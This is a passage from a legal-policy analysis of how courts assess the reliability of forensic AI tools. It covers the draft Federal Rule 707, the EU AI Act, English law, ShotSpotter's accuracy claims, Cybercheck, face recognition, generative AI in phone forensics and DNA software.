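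| (c) Notice | The other side must receive reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond. |
| (d) Judicial notice | The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. |
| (e) Definition | Artificial intelligence is a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. |

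The committee's draft note to the rule lists five matters that a judge would usually consider. Each would require specific information from an evaluation or a case file.

| Matter for the judge | What the prosecution would need to report |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case | Where the training data came from, and how much of it covers each relevant group, language or type of recording |
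| Whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case | Both error rates for each condition, with the number of tests, and a list of untested conditions |
| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output | Version, settings, random seed, logs and how long the operator keeps them |
| Whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it | Who designed, paid for and ran each test, and the terms of any research licence |
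| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why the process works | The method, threshold, known faults and operator's choices, in as much detail as a human expert would have to disclose |

The validation factor is probably the most useful to the defence. A tool trained on unrepresentative data is suspect but may still do well on a fair test, and one trained on suitable data may fail on blurred images. If a vendor will not describe its training data, test results under conditions like those in the defendant's case can make up for much of what is missing.

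The committee does not say how close counts as "sufficiently similar", and it does not explicitly ask for error rates by condition. A lawyer can fill this gap with the voice comparison consensus described earlier, which recommends measuring the differences between the test recordings and the evidence. The judge can then consider a specific difference, such as 30 seconds of speech in the test and eight seconds in the case.

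The draft note also covers systems whose results nobody can explain, which would include most face recognition models. Under the note, the judge should find in most such cases that the prosecution has not shown the method to be reliable. The prosecution can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee does not define "low", so the two sides would have to argue about which error rate applies and how high it can be.

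Even if it takes effect, the rule would not cover much of the forensic software now in use. A DNA analyst normally testifies as an expert, so Rule 702 already governs the software's result. Prosecutors seldom offer face searches in evidence. The rule would matter most when an officer or technician presents a program's conclusion, such as a gunshot alert or an analysis of a phone's contents. But because the committee describes the rule's requirements as the same as those of Rule 702, a lawyer can already cite the committee's five factors at a Rule 702 hearing as nonbinding guidance on what reliability means for software.

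### Who wants the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already require experts under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She said AI evidence offered without an expert was an anticipated problem that had not yet appeared in court. She also warned that many routinely used technologies combine AI with other software, and that judicial notice was too subjective a way to exempt those that courts already accept. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the first draft, with the department casting the only vote against.

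Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence, for example from Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, she said, but if an AI tool searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships, that analysis is expert work. Andrea Roth added that a judge could currently admit such an analysis through a lay witness with no scrutiny under Rule 702, which she called untenable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

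Court records are a poor way to settle this factual disagreement, because no judge rules on the evidence if a defendant pleads guilty or the lawyer does not object. A lack of rulings is therefore only weak support for the department's view. The defenders' examples show that such evidence exists, but not how often it appears. The Justice Department could help by counting the federal cases in which its prosecutors have used AI output without an expert.

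Business groups had different objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, could include a computer printout. The committee largely accepted this criticism and changed the term to "artificial intelligence", but the new definition is also broad. It could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers DNA software whose statistical rules people wrote by hand.

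The same group argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because setting out how to admit AI output without an expert might persuade parties to try. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and their lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Criminal defence lawyers have good reason to share that concern.

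The committee considered three ways of handling machine output. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred the compromise now in part (b), partly because good validation tests might one day make an expert unnecessary. Requiring an expert at trial would give the defence somebody to cross-examine in every case. The compromise would give vendors a reason to publish strong validation studies, but it could leave defence lawyers with no witness to question about them. The committee's draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

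The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards on human experts. Others want separate standards for machines. One comment quoted in the committee's January 2026 hearing papers objected that each reader would have to work out how terms written for human experts apply to models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, answered that separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relies on AI, because the same testimony would have to meet both sets. Bellin instead proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, which would exclude them unless an exception applied.

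### Where the draft stands

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to republish it and to take the compromise version to a conference of technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* dates the committee's meeting to 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee's published papers contain no decision after May, and the committee will probably report on the October meeting to its parent body, the Standing Committee, in January 2027.

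A revised Rule 707 would need a new round of public comment, then approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could still block it. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date more than three years away, which means December 2029. The rule would bind only federal courts, although many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

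The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party who says a recording is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show the recording is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, so several committee members saw no need for the rule yet. Capra said even the companies that build these AI tools have no reliable way to detect their output.

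Under this draft, a detector's false negative rate could decide whether a jury sees a recording. Suppose a detector misses 29% of fake images, as the best commercial product did in the 2024 tests described earlier, and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. A genuine image is then 3.4 times as likely as a fake to go unflagged (99% against 29%). Starting from even odds, a disputed image that the detector does not flag is 77% likely to be genuine, which meets the standard of more likely than not. If the detector misses 60% of the kind of fake at issue in the case, that probability falls to 62%. The judge therefore needs the miss rate for that kind of fake, and a reason for the starting odds that doesn't depend on the detector.

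### Rulings that turned on validation

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the best-known American ruling on AI-altered evidence, the trial judge applied the *Frye* test of general acceptance and excluded an AI-enhanced video that the defence wanted to show jurors. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defence. The video was a bystander's phone recording that a video editor had sharpened with software from Topaz Labs.

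The software had added detail that was not in the original video. The prosecution's analyst found that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The defence's expert did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software, and forensic video analysts had not reviewed or accepted the method. The judge also worried that a trial within a trial about how the model worked would confuse jurors. Puloka could still use the original video.

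A usable evaluation would have taken clear recordings, degraded them to the quality of a phone video, enhanced them with the software and counted how often it added or removed something that matters, such as an object in a hand. Nobody offered the judge such a test. Defence lawyers should expect judges to hold AI evidence from the defence to the same requirements as the prosecution's.

Courts differ in how closely they compare a tool's tests with the case. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge who had excluded a result from the DNA program STRmix. The defendant had allegedly left about 7% of the DNA in a three-person mixture on a gun, below the 20% minimum for which PCAST considered the method established in 2016. The appeals court cited a study in which the program excluded about 99% of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. That average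 cannot show how often the program errs when somebody has left 7% of a small sample.

In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, by contrast, the laboratory's validated range decided the outcome. Defence lawyers can compare a sample with that range more easily than they can attack the program in general, because they need only the laboratory's validation report and the details of the sample. The comparison also lets a judge exclude one result without casting doubt on every other case that used the software.

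### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates forensic AI tools before anyone uses them in a case. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that law enforcement uses to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions, and those that identify people remotely from biometric data, including by searching recorded images.

The developer of a high-risk system must meet several duties that match the needs of a defence lawyer:

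- **Data:** The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
- **Documentation:** The developer must keep technical documentation that covers the system's design, data, testing and known limits, and the system must log its operation automatically.
- **Accuracy:** The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, the measures used and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups of people.

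These duties are more specific than anything in Rule 702, but the defence has no general right to see the results. The detailed documentation goes to regulators, and the developer's instructions go to the police force that uses the system. Police systems are listed in a non-public section of the EU's database of high-risk AI, and confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and sensitive police information. For most evidence tools, the developer assesses its own compliance, and no outside laboratory checks the error rates.

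Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision, and national law can restrict that right. The article does not oblige police to hand over validation data. A defence lawyer would more often rely on national disclosure rules and a 2012 EU directive that gives suspects access to the case materials. The Act does help in one respect, because it obliges developers to create documents that the lawyer can request by name. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Act's preamble that suspects have difficulty obtaining meaningful information about these systems and challenging their results.

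Some forensic tools may not qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's original proposal listed police deepfake detectors as high-risk, but lawmakers dropped that entry. A detector may still be high-risk as a tool for evaluating the reliability of evidence, though a vendor could argue that the deletion shows lawmakers meant to exclude detectors.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 but gave older systems used by public authorities until August 2030. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for police and biometric systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lawyer should check the amended timetable before arguing that a developer has already breached the duties.

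### England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, sets quality standards for forensic work. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the regulator legal powers, and a statutory code of practice has applied since October 2023. The code covers a specified list of forensic activities, so a lawyer should first check whether the activity in the case is listed.

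For those activities, a laboratory must define what its users need from a method, set acceptance criteria, test the method against them and record the outcome. It should test first on simulated casework and then, where possible and appropriate, on real casework material to confirm that the method works. An expert's report must declare whether the work complied with the code, so the defence learns of any admitted failure to comply from the report itself.

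The 2021 Act makes the code admissible in court and lets judges take a breach into account. A breach does not automatically exclude the evidence, so the lawyer still has to explain how the breach could have affected the result. The regulator can also investigate and prohibit work that puts justice at risk, which no US federal body can do for state and local crime laboratories.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the older common-law presumption applied again.

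The risk became clear through Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, which wrongly showed money missing from branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases that relied on its data. A defendant had to point to a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked, but the Post Office and Horizon's developer, Fujitsu, held the records of known errors. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

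From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested separating software that generates evidence from devices that only record it, such as a phone that stores a text message. A useful reform would require prosecutors to disclose a system's version, known faults and audit results before they could rely on the presumption, so that the defence had a fair chance to produce evidence of a malfunction.

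Reforming the presumption would help most with coding errors like the ones in STRmix and less with face recognition, because a model can work as its developer intended and still pick the wrong person. A lawyer challenging such a result has to rely on the rules for expert evidence, under which English judges consider the quality of the data and the margin of uncertainty.

### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

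The most demanding American proposal is the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It would have directed NIST to set testing standards for forensic software and run a testing programme. The standards would have specified the types of test data and the performance figures to report, and addressed differences between demographic groups. Developers would have had to publish documentation on how they built and tested their programs.

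In federal criminal cases, the bill would also have stopped developers from using trade secrecy to withhold relevant evidence, and would have given defendants a working copy of the program and its source code, including earlier versions. Federal prosecutors could have used results only from software that had gone through the NIST programme, and laboratories would have had to validate the software themselves.

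The bill would have solved a problem that Rule 702 leaves to each defendant, because the test results would exist before anyone was charged. It would have been expensive, and developers could reasonably fear that a rival might obtain their code through a criminal case. It would not have bound state courts, which handle most prosecutions. If the NIST test covered only a few conditions, judges might have treated a pass as proof that the software works on every sample.

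Congress passed none of the three versions, and the 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In May 2026 the chief counsel to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules told its members that no pending bill would directly affect the Rules of Evidence.

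## What vendors publish now

US evidence law does not require vendors of forensic AI tools to publish evaluations, so what a defence lawyer can find depends on the kind of tool. DNA software has a large public record, and face recognition vendors can cite a government test. The best-known gunshot detection company advertises an accuracy figure that it calculates from customer complaints. Error rates are very hard to find for the newest products, which use generative AI to summarise phone contents.

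### Where the 97% for gunshot detection comes from

SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that picks up loud bangs across a neighbourhood. Software estimates where each sound came from and whether it was gunfire. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound. The company aims to finish this within 60 seconds of the shot.

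SoundThinking (2024) reports that courts have accepted its evidence in more than 340 cases in 24 states. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) describes the case of Michael Williams, who spent a year in jail on a Chicago murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, although no witness, motive or physical evidence connected him to the killing. Max is not a neutral observer, because he heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago.

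Max cites company figures for eleven months of 2021, when reviewers in Chicago rejected 648,332 of the 691,392 sounds that the software had classed as gunfire, or 94%. He concludes that either the software or the reviewers must be badly wrong. A more innocent explanation is that the company sets the software to pass on anything doubtful. The accuracy of the alerts would then depend almost entirely on the reviewers, and Max found no study of how often they err. If they wrongly accepted 1% of the sounds that were not gunfire, and all their rejections were correct, about 6,500 of the 43,060 alerts they approved would be false, or 15%.

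SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The main support for both figures is Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned. The auditors took the 270,367 alerts that the company sent in 2022 and counted the errors that police customers had reported and that the company had accepted after its own review. These errors were alerts with no gunfire, shots that the system missed or dismissed, and shots that it placed more than 25 metres from the right spot. The result was 97.63% accuracy, with 0.36% of alerts false, or about 970. (This is the share of alerts that were wrong. A false positive rate in the usual sense would be the share of harmless sounds that led to an alert.)

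An alert that nobody complains about therefore counts as correct. For a false alert to count as an error, officers have to establish that there was no gunfire, their department has to report it, and SoundThinking has to agree:

Reported share = actual share × P(police establish the cause) × P(they report it) × P(the company agrees)

Suppose 20% of alerts are false, police establish the real cause of 20% of those, they report 10% of the cases they establish, and the company accepts 90% of the reports. The company would then publish a false alert rate of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36%, when the true rate is more than 55 times as high. It would publish the same figure if only 0.36% of alerts were false, police reported every one, and the company accepted every report.

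There is some evidence about how often police report errors. In response to a subpoena, SoundThinking listed only 27 requests from Chicago in 2020 to reclassify an alert, according to Max. The city was then receiving roughly 35,000 alerts a year, so police questioned fewer than one in a thousand. New York's officers doubted alerts far more often, classing 47 of 940 (5%) in June 2023 as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. That is 14 times the share in the company's audit, though the New York figure covers a single month in one city.

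The company's auditors, Edgeworth Analytics, checked whether poor reporting inflates the accuracy figure. In *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), they removed the 10% of customers that reported least, and accuracy for 2021 fell only from 97.79% to 97.26%. This check works only if the other 90% report most of their errors. If a typical department reports one false alert in fifty, removing the worst reporters changes very little. A more informative check would use only departments that investigate every alert and report every outcome. It might underestimate accuracy somewhat, since some departments may report a lot because their systems work badly.

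### What the city audits measured

City auditors have reported much lower percentages, which critics often quote as if they were accuracy rates. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. In New York, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months the Comptroller's auditors sampled.

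These percentages measure how often officers found proof of a shot, not how often a shot was fired. In its letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking accuses the auditors of measuring "the wrong thing". It points out that revolvers do not eject casings, gunmen fire from cars or pick up their casings, and witnesses refuse to talk. It also cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shots fired in New York never lead to a 911 call. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes the same case for Chicago. The company is right about this, and Max accepts that the Chicago data do not translate into an 89% false positive rate.

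An alert without proof of gunfire doesn't show whether the tool was right. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, New York police confirmed 122, classed 47 as unfounded and could not resolve 771. The share of false alerts was therefore between 5%, if all the unresolved alerts were gunfire, and 87%, if none were. SoundThinking's method treats nearly all unresolved alerts as correct, so its false-alert figure falls at or below the bottom of this range.

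SoundThinking also sent the Comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it said, even an untrained listener could hear gunshots. They may well show that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but the company chose the recordings. An independent tester could instead take a random sample of unresolved alerts, mix them with recordings of known gunshots and firecrackers, and ask listeners to classify them all without knowing which was which. The known recordings would show how often the listeners were wrong.

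Better police records would help too. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) studied 18 months of alerts in the North Carolina city. Their main source, a ShotSpotter spreadsheet called the "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook", had no field for whether officers had confirmed gunfire. They concluded that they could not assess the system's accuracy. CityView, a local news outlet, reports their estimate that at most 24% of alerts without a matching 911 call could be linked to confirmed gunfire. In *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, SoundThinking says the study confirms that the system brings police to gunfire faster and more precisely. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many alerts were false.

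San Jose, California, did better with a rival system from Flock Safety. Wired (2024) reports that the city received 123 alerts in four months. Police confirmed 50% as gunfire and 34% as something else, such as fireworks or a backfiring car, which left 16% unresolved. The share of false alerts was between 34% and 50%. These figures don't measure ShotSpotter's accuracy, but they show that police can resolve most alerts if they try.

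### A contract score that rises with false alerts

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

Alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings detected but dismissed)

The company's score is the number of alerts sent divided by the sum of alerts sent, shootings missed and shootings dismissed, so false alerts raise it. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five, which gave a score of 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts for firecrackers, it would have scored 270/300, or 90%, and met the target.

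The formula also counts only the missed shootings that police learn about. SoundThinking's own argument about 911 calls suggests that police never learn about most of them. If police hear about one missed shooting in four, the 30 known misses in February 2022 represent 120 actual ones. Even if every alert was real, the system caught 105 of 225 shootings, or 47%. This figure is rough, because people are probably more likely to report a shooting that wounds someone. Journalists who analysed shootings in Chicago for Type Investigations (2024) concluded that the system routinely missed shootings in its coverage area. A missed shot can matter a great deal to a defendant who says somebody else fired first.

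Manhattan missed the target in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, while the other boroughs met it throughout 2022. The vendor blamed noise, construction and dense buildings. In the first half of 2023, every borough scored above 90%. These borough figures, which come from city auditors rather than the vendor, are the closest thing to public results by condition.

### Controlled tests of gunshot detection

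In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking disputes the claim that it has never published validation test results. It has a point about location accuracy. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, all company employees, analysed tests in Pittsburgh in which people fired three guns from nine positions (*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, 2021).

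The system locates a shot by comparing when the sound reaches each sensor. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so it reaches a sensor 340 metres farther away a second later. In two dimensions, four well-placed sensors are enough to identify a single location. Echoes and detours around buildings delay the sound, and the company's software accepts a mismatch of up to 40 milliseconds, or about 14 metres of travel, between the measured and predicted arrival times. Calhoun and colleagues reran the calculation on random subsets of the sensors. With six or more sensors, the calculation placed 96% of shots within 15 metres.

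A lawyer can use this result by asking how many sensors helped locate the shot in the case. Calhoun and colleagues also released the recordings and timing data, so outsiders can repeat their work. But they tested only real gunshots, so the results cannot show how often the system mistakes other sounds for gunfire. Max adds that the shooters stood in open car parks and playing fields on a quiet autumn night.

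Max describes a fuller test, run on a similar system called SECURES in two Virginia cities. Agencies independent of the developer set off both guns and firecrackers to measure missed gunshots and false alarms, and warned that their results applied only to those cities. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told a Chicago council committee in 2021 that the company does not run such tests on installed systems, and cited its long experience instead. Outsiders would struggle to run them, because the company does not tell even New York's police exactly where the sensors are.

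Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. Its council voted 43 to 7 on 18 November 2026 to have a gunshot detection contract finalised within 30 days, according to SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*. The headline results on that page include faster ambulances and more recovered shell casings, but no error rate. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is changing its plan to test the technology. A pilot that included live fire, firecrackers and a recorded outcome for every alert would give Chicago the error rates that the vendor has not published.

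### Cybercheck

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck as a way to show that a suspect had been at a crime scene. It said its software searched public online data, such as social media profiles and email addresses, and worked out where the suspect had been. Cybercheck's creator, Adam Mosher, said it was more than 90% accurate. NBC News reported in 2024 that, according to prosecutors in a New York case, police had used the tool in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states.

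In 2023, a New York judge excluded a Cybercheck report because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge excluded another after Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose how the software worked.

A 90% accuracy figure would mean little even if it were correct. If police checked 100 people, five of whom had been at the scene, the tool would wrongly place nine or ten of the others there.

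The claim would also have been easy to test without revealing the code. Volunteers could have carried phones that logged their movements for a month. The company would then have reported where each volunteer had been, and an independent tester could have counted the errors. A judge offered a similar tool can reasonably ask for such a test before hearing any argument about trade secrets.

### Face recognition and the NIST rankings

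Vendors such as NEC and IDEMIA publicise their good results in NIST's face recognition tests. A high ranking is real evidence that an algorithm is good. No gunshot detection vendor has anything comparable.

A ranking of face recognition algorithms usually orders them by their miss rate at one false positive rate. It does not reflect four things that the police control: the quality of the probe photos, the size and condition of the database, the threshold, and the skill of the officer who picks a face from the list.

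A police force's choices, such as where it sets the threshold, can matter more than which vendor it uses. If one algorithm misses 0.15% of people and another misses 0.30%, the better one finds three more people in every 2,000 searches. In the British test of the Cognitec algorithm, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2.7%.

Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, criticises the court's reasoning in *United States v. Miller* (2021). The court treated the face match as a lead that a detective had "confirmed", although the match had influenced the detective's identification.

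A vendor could make its NIST results more useful by also publishing error rates for surveillance images at each threshold its product offers. The police would still have to measure how well their own reviewers do.

### Generative AI in digital forensics

Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics sell software that police use to extract and search the contents of phones and computers. These products now include AI features that summarise conversations, translate messages or sort images. Neither company appears to have published error rates for these features.

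Each feature needs its own measurements. A summary can leave out a relevant message, invent a statement, or attribute one person's words to another. Translation needs separate results for each language and dialect. Resch's *Generative Suspicion* cites a Justice Department warning that a tool tuned to American English may render Mexican Spanish or Haitian Creole badly. For image sorting, the evaluation should give the false positive and false negative rates for each category, because mistakes about weapons and child abuse have different consequences.

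Vendors usually say that an examiner checks whatever the tool finds. In Magnet Forensics' *Why is AI held to a higher standard than I am?* (2025), Brandon Epstein, a specialist at the company and former detective, compares the tool to an intern who flags messages for him to read. This check catches false positives but not what the tool missed.

Suppose a phone holds 50,000 messages, of which 200 matter, and the tool flags 180 of those along with 1,000 others. The examiner reads all 1,180 and discards the 1,000, but never sees the other 20 that matter, one of which might support an alibi. Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages only partly solves this. If the examiner reads 300 and finds nothing relevant, the upper bound on the share of relevant messages is about 1%, or 488 of the 48,820 unflagged messages.

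Testing the tool beforehand on phones with planted messages is much more efficient. If a laboratory plants 300 relevant messages that resemble real ones and the tool finds them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%, or two of the 200 messages in this example.

Records matter more here than for most tools because a generative model can give a different answer each time it runs. The defence needs the model version, settings, prompt and original output, as well as the officer's final text. Resch illustrates the problem of missing records with Axon's Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, reported that a draft had placed an officer at a scene where he had not been, and they stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives. Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not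 keep original drafts, so nobody could later compare the software's text with the officer's edits.

Practitioners are more cautious than vendors are in their marketing. At a digital forensics conference, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) recommended AI for generating leads, classifying documents and emails, and helping with code. They said AI should not drive decisions such as whether an image depicts a child. They called the examiner's duty to validate results "non-delegable", meaning that examiners cannot leave it to a lawyer or judge to work out whether the output is reliable.

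### Is AI held to a higher standard?

Epstein argues in *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans* that courts trust examiners although nobody has measured how much relevant data they miss. Two examiners can search the same phone and return different items, and a judge may accept both. Lawyers ask examiners broad questions about their training but ask AI vendors for source code and training data.

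He is right that human searches of digital evidence are largely untested, and that critics sometimes demand things of software that tell them little. But his experience in a Colorado case weakens the rest of his argument. The judge held a *Daubert* hearing on a method he had developed for estimating a car's speed from dashcam footage, and asked whether the method had been peer reviewed, whether it rested on sound principles, and what its error rate was. Defence lawyers ask the same questions about AI. Scientists have also tested human experts in other fields, including the fingerprint examiners whose error rates PCAST reported.

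Epstein compares AI with self-driving cars, which people distrust even though they often have better safety records than human drivers. Those records can be compared only because someone counted the crashes for both. Nobody has counted errors in the same way for AI summaries or for the people they would replace. Epstein says that measuring human examiners isn't really feasible, yet he proposes testing AI on datasets with known contents. Laboratories could give the same datasets to examiners working with and without the software, and compare how much each group misses.

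Software also warrants stricter standards than any single examiner. Different examiners make different mistakes, so a second one may catch what the first missed. But if both rely on the same software, both may miss the same message, and so may every other laboratory that uses it.

### DNA software

Of these tools, probabilistic genotyping software has by far the best public record. The published studies include pooled results from 31 laboratories, and STRmix's vendor publishes a list of the software's coding faults, which no other vendor discussed here seems to match. One likely reason is that laboratories must validate the DNA software they buy under professional standards, while police departments that buy gunshot alerts have no comparable duty.

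The published record still contains few raw results, few error rates for combinations of conditions, and too few tests run without the developer's involvement.

Courts have not pressed vendors hard to disclose more. Afroze notes that the appeals court in *Gissantaner* did not require error rates by condition, and in *Chubbs* (2015) a California appeals court declined to order a developer to hand over its source code. A vendor whose evidence is admitted without this information has little commercial reason to publish it.

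### How the tools compare

| Tool | Test data | Error rates | Results by condition | Records | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot detection (ShotSpotter) | Live gunfire in Pittsburgh; no firecrackers or traffic noise | 97% accuracy, based on customer complaints | Location accuracy by number of sensors; borough scores from city auditors | Recordings and timing data for court cases | Pittsburgh data are public; sensor locations are secret |
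| Location from online data (Cybercheck) | None known | "Over 90%" accuracy, with no published test behind it | None known | Creator refused to disclose the method to a court | None known |
| Face recognition | NIST's own photos, which vendors never see | Both kinds, at set thresholds | By image type and demographic group in NIST tests; rarely for real surveillance stills | Police hold the version, threshold and candidate list, if they kept them | NIST tests the algorithms; the defence usually needs a court order |
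| Generative AI in digital forensics | None known | None known | None known | Prompts and original drafts may not survive | Laboratories that buy the software can test it on prepared phones |
| Probabilistic genotyping | DNA mixtures from known contributors | Published for many laboratories | Often by number of contributors or amount of DNA, seldom by both together | Public list of coding faults for STRmix; raw results seldom published | Some code reviews under court order; some vendors refuse research licences |
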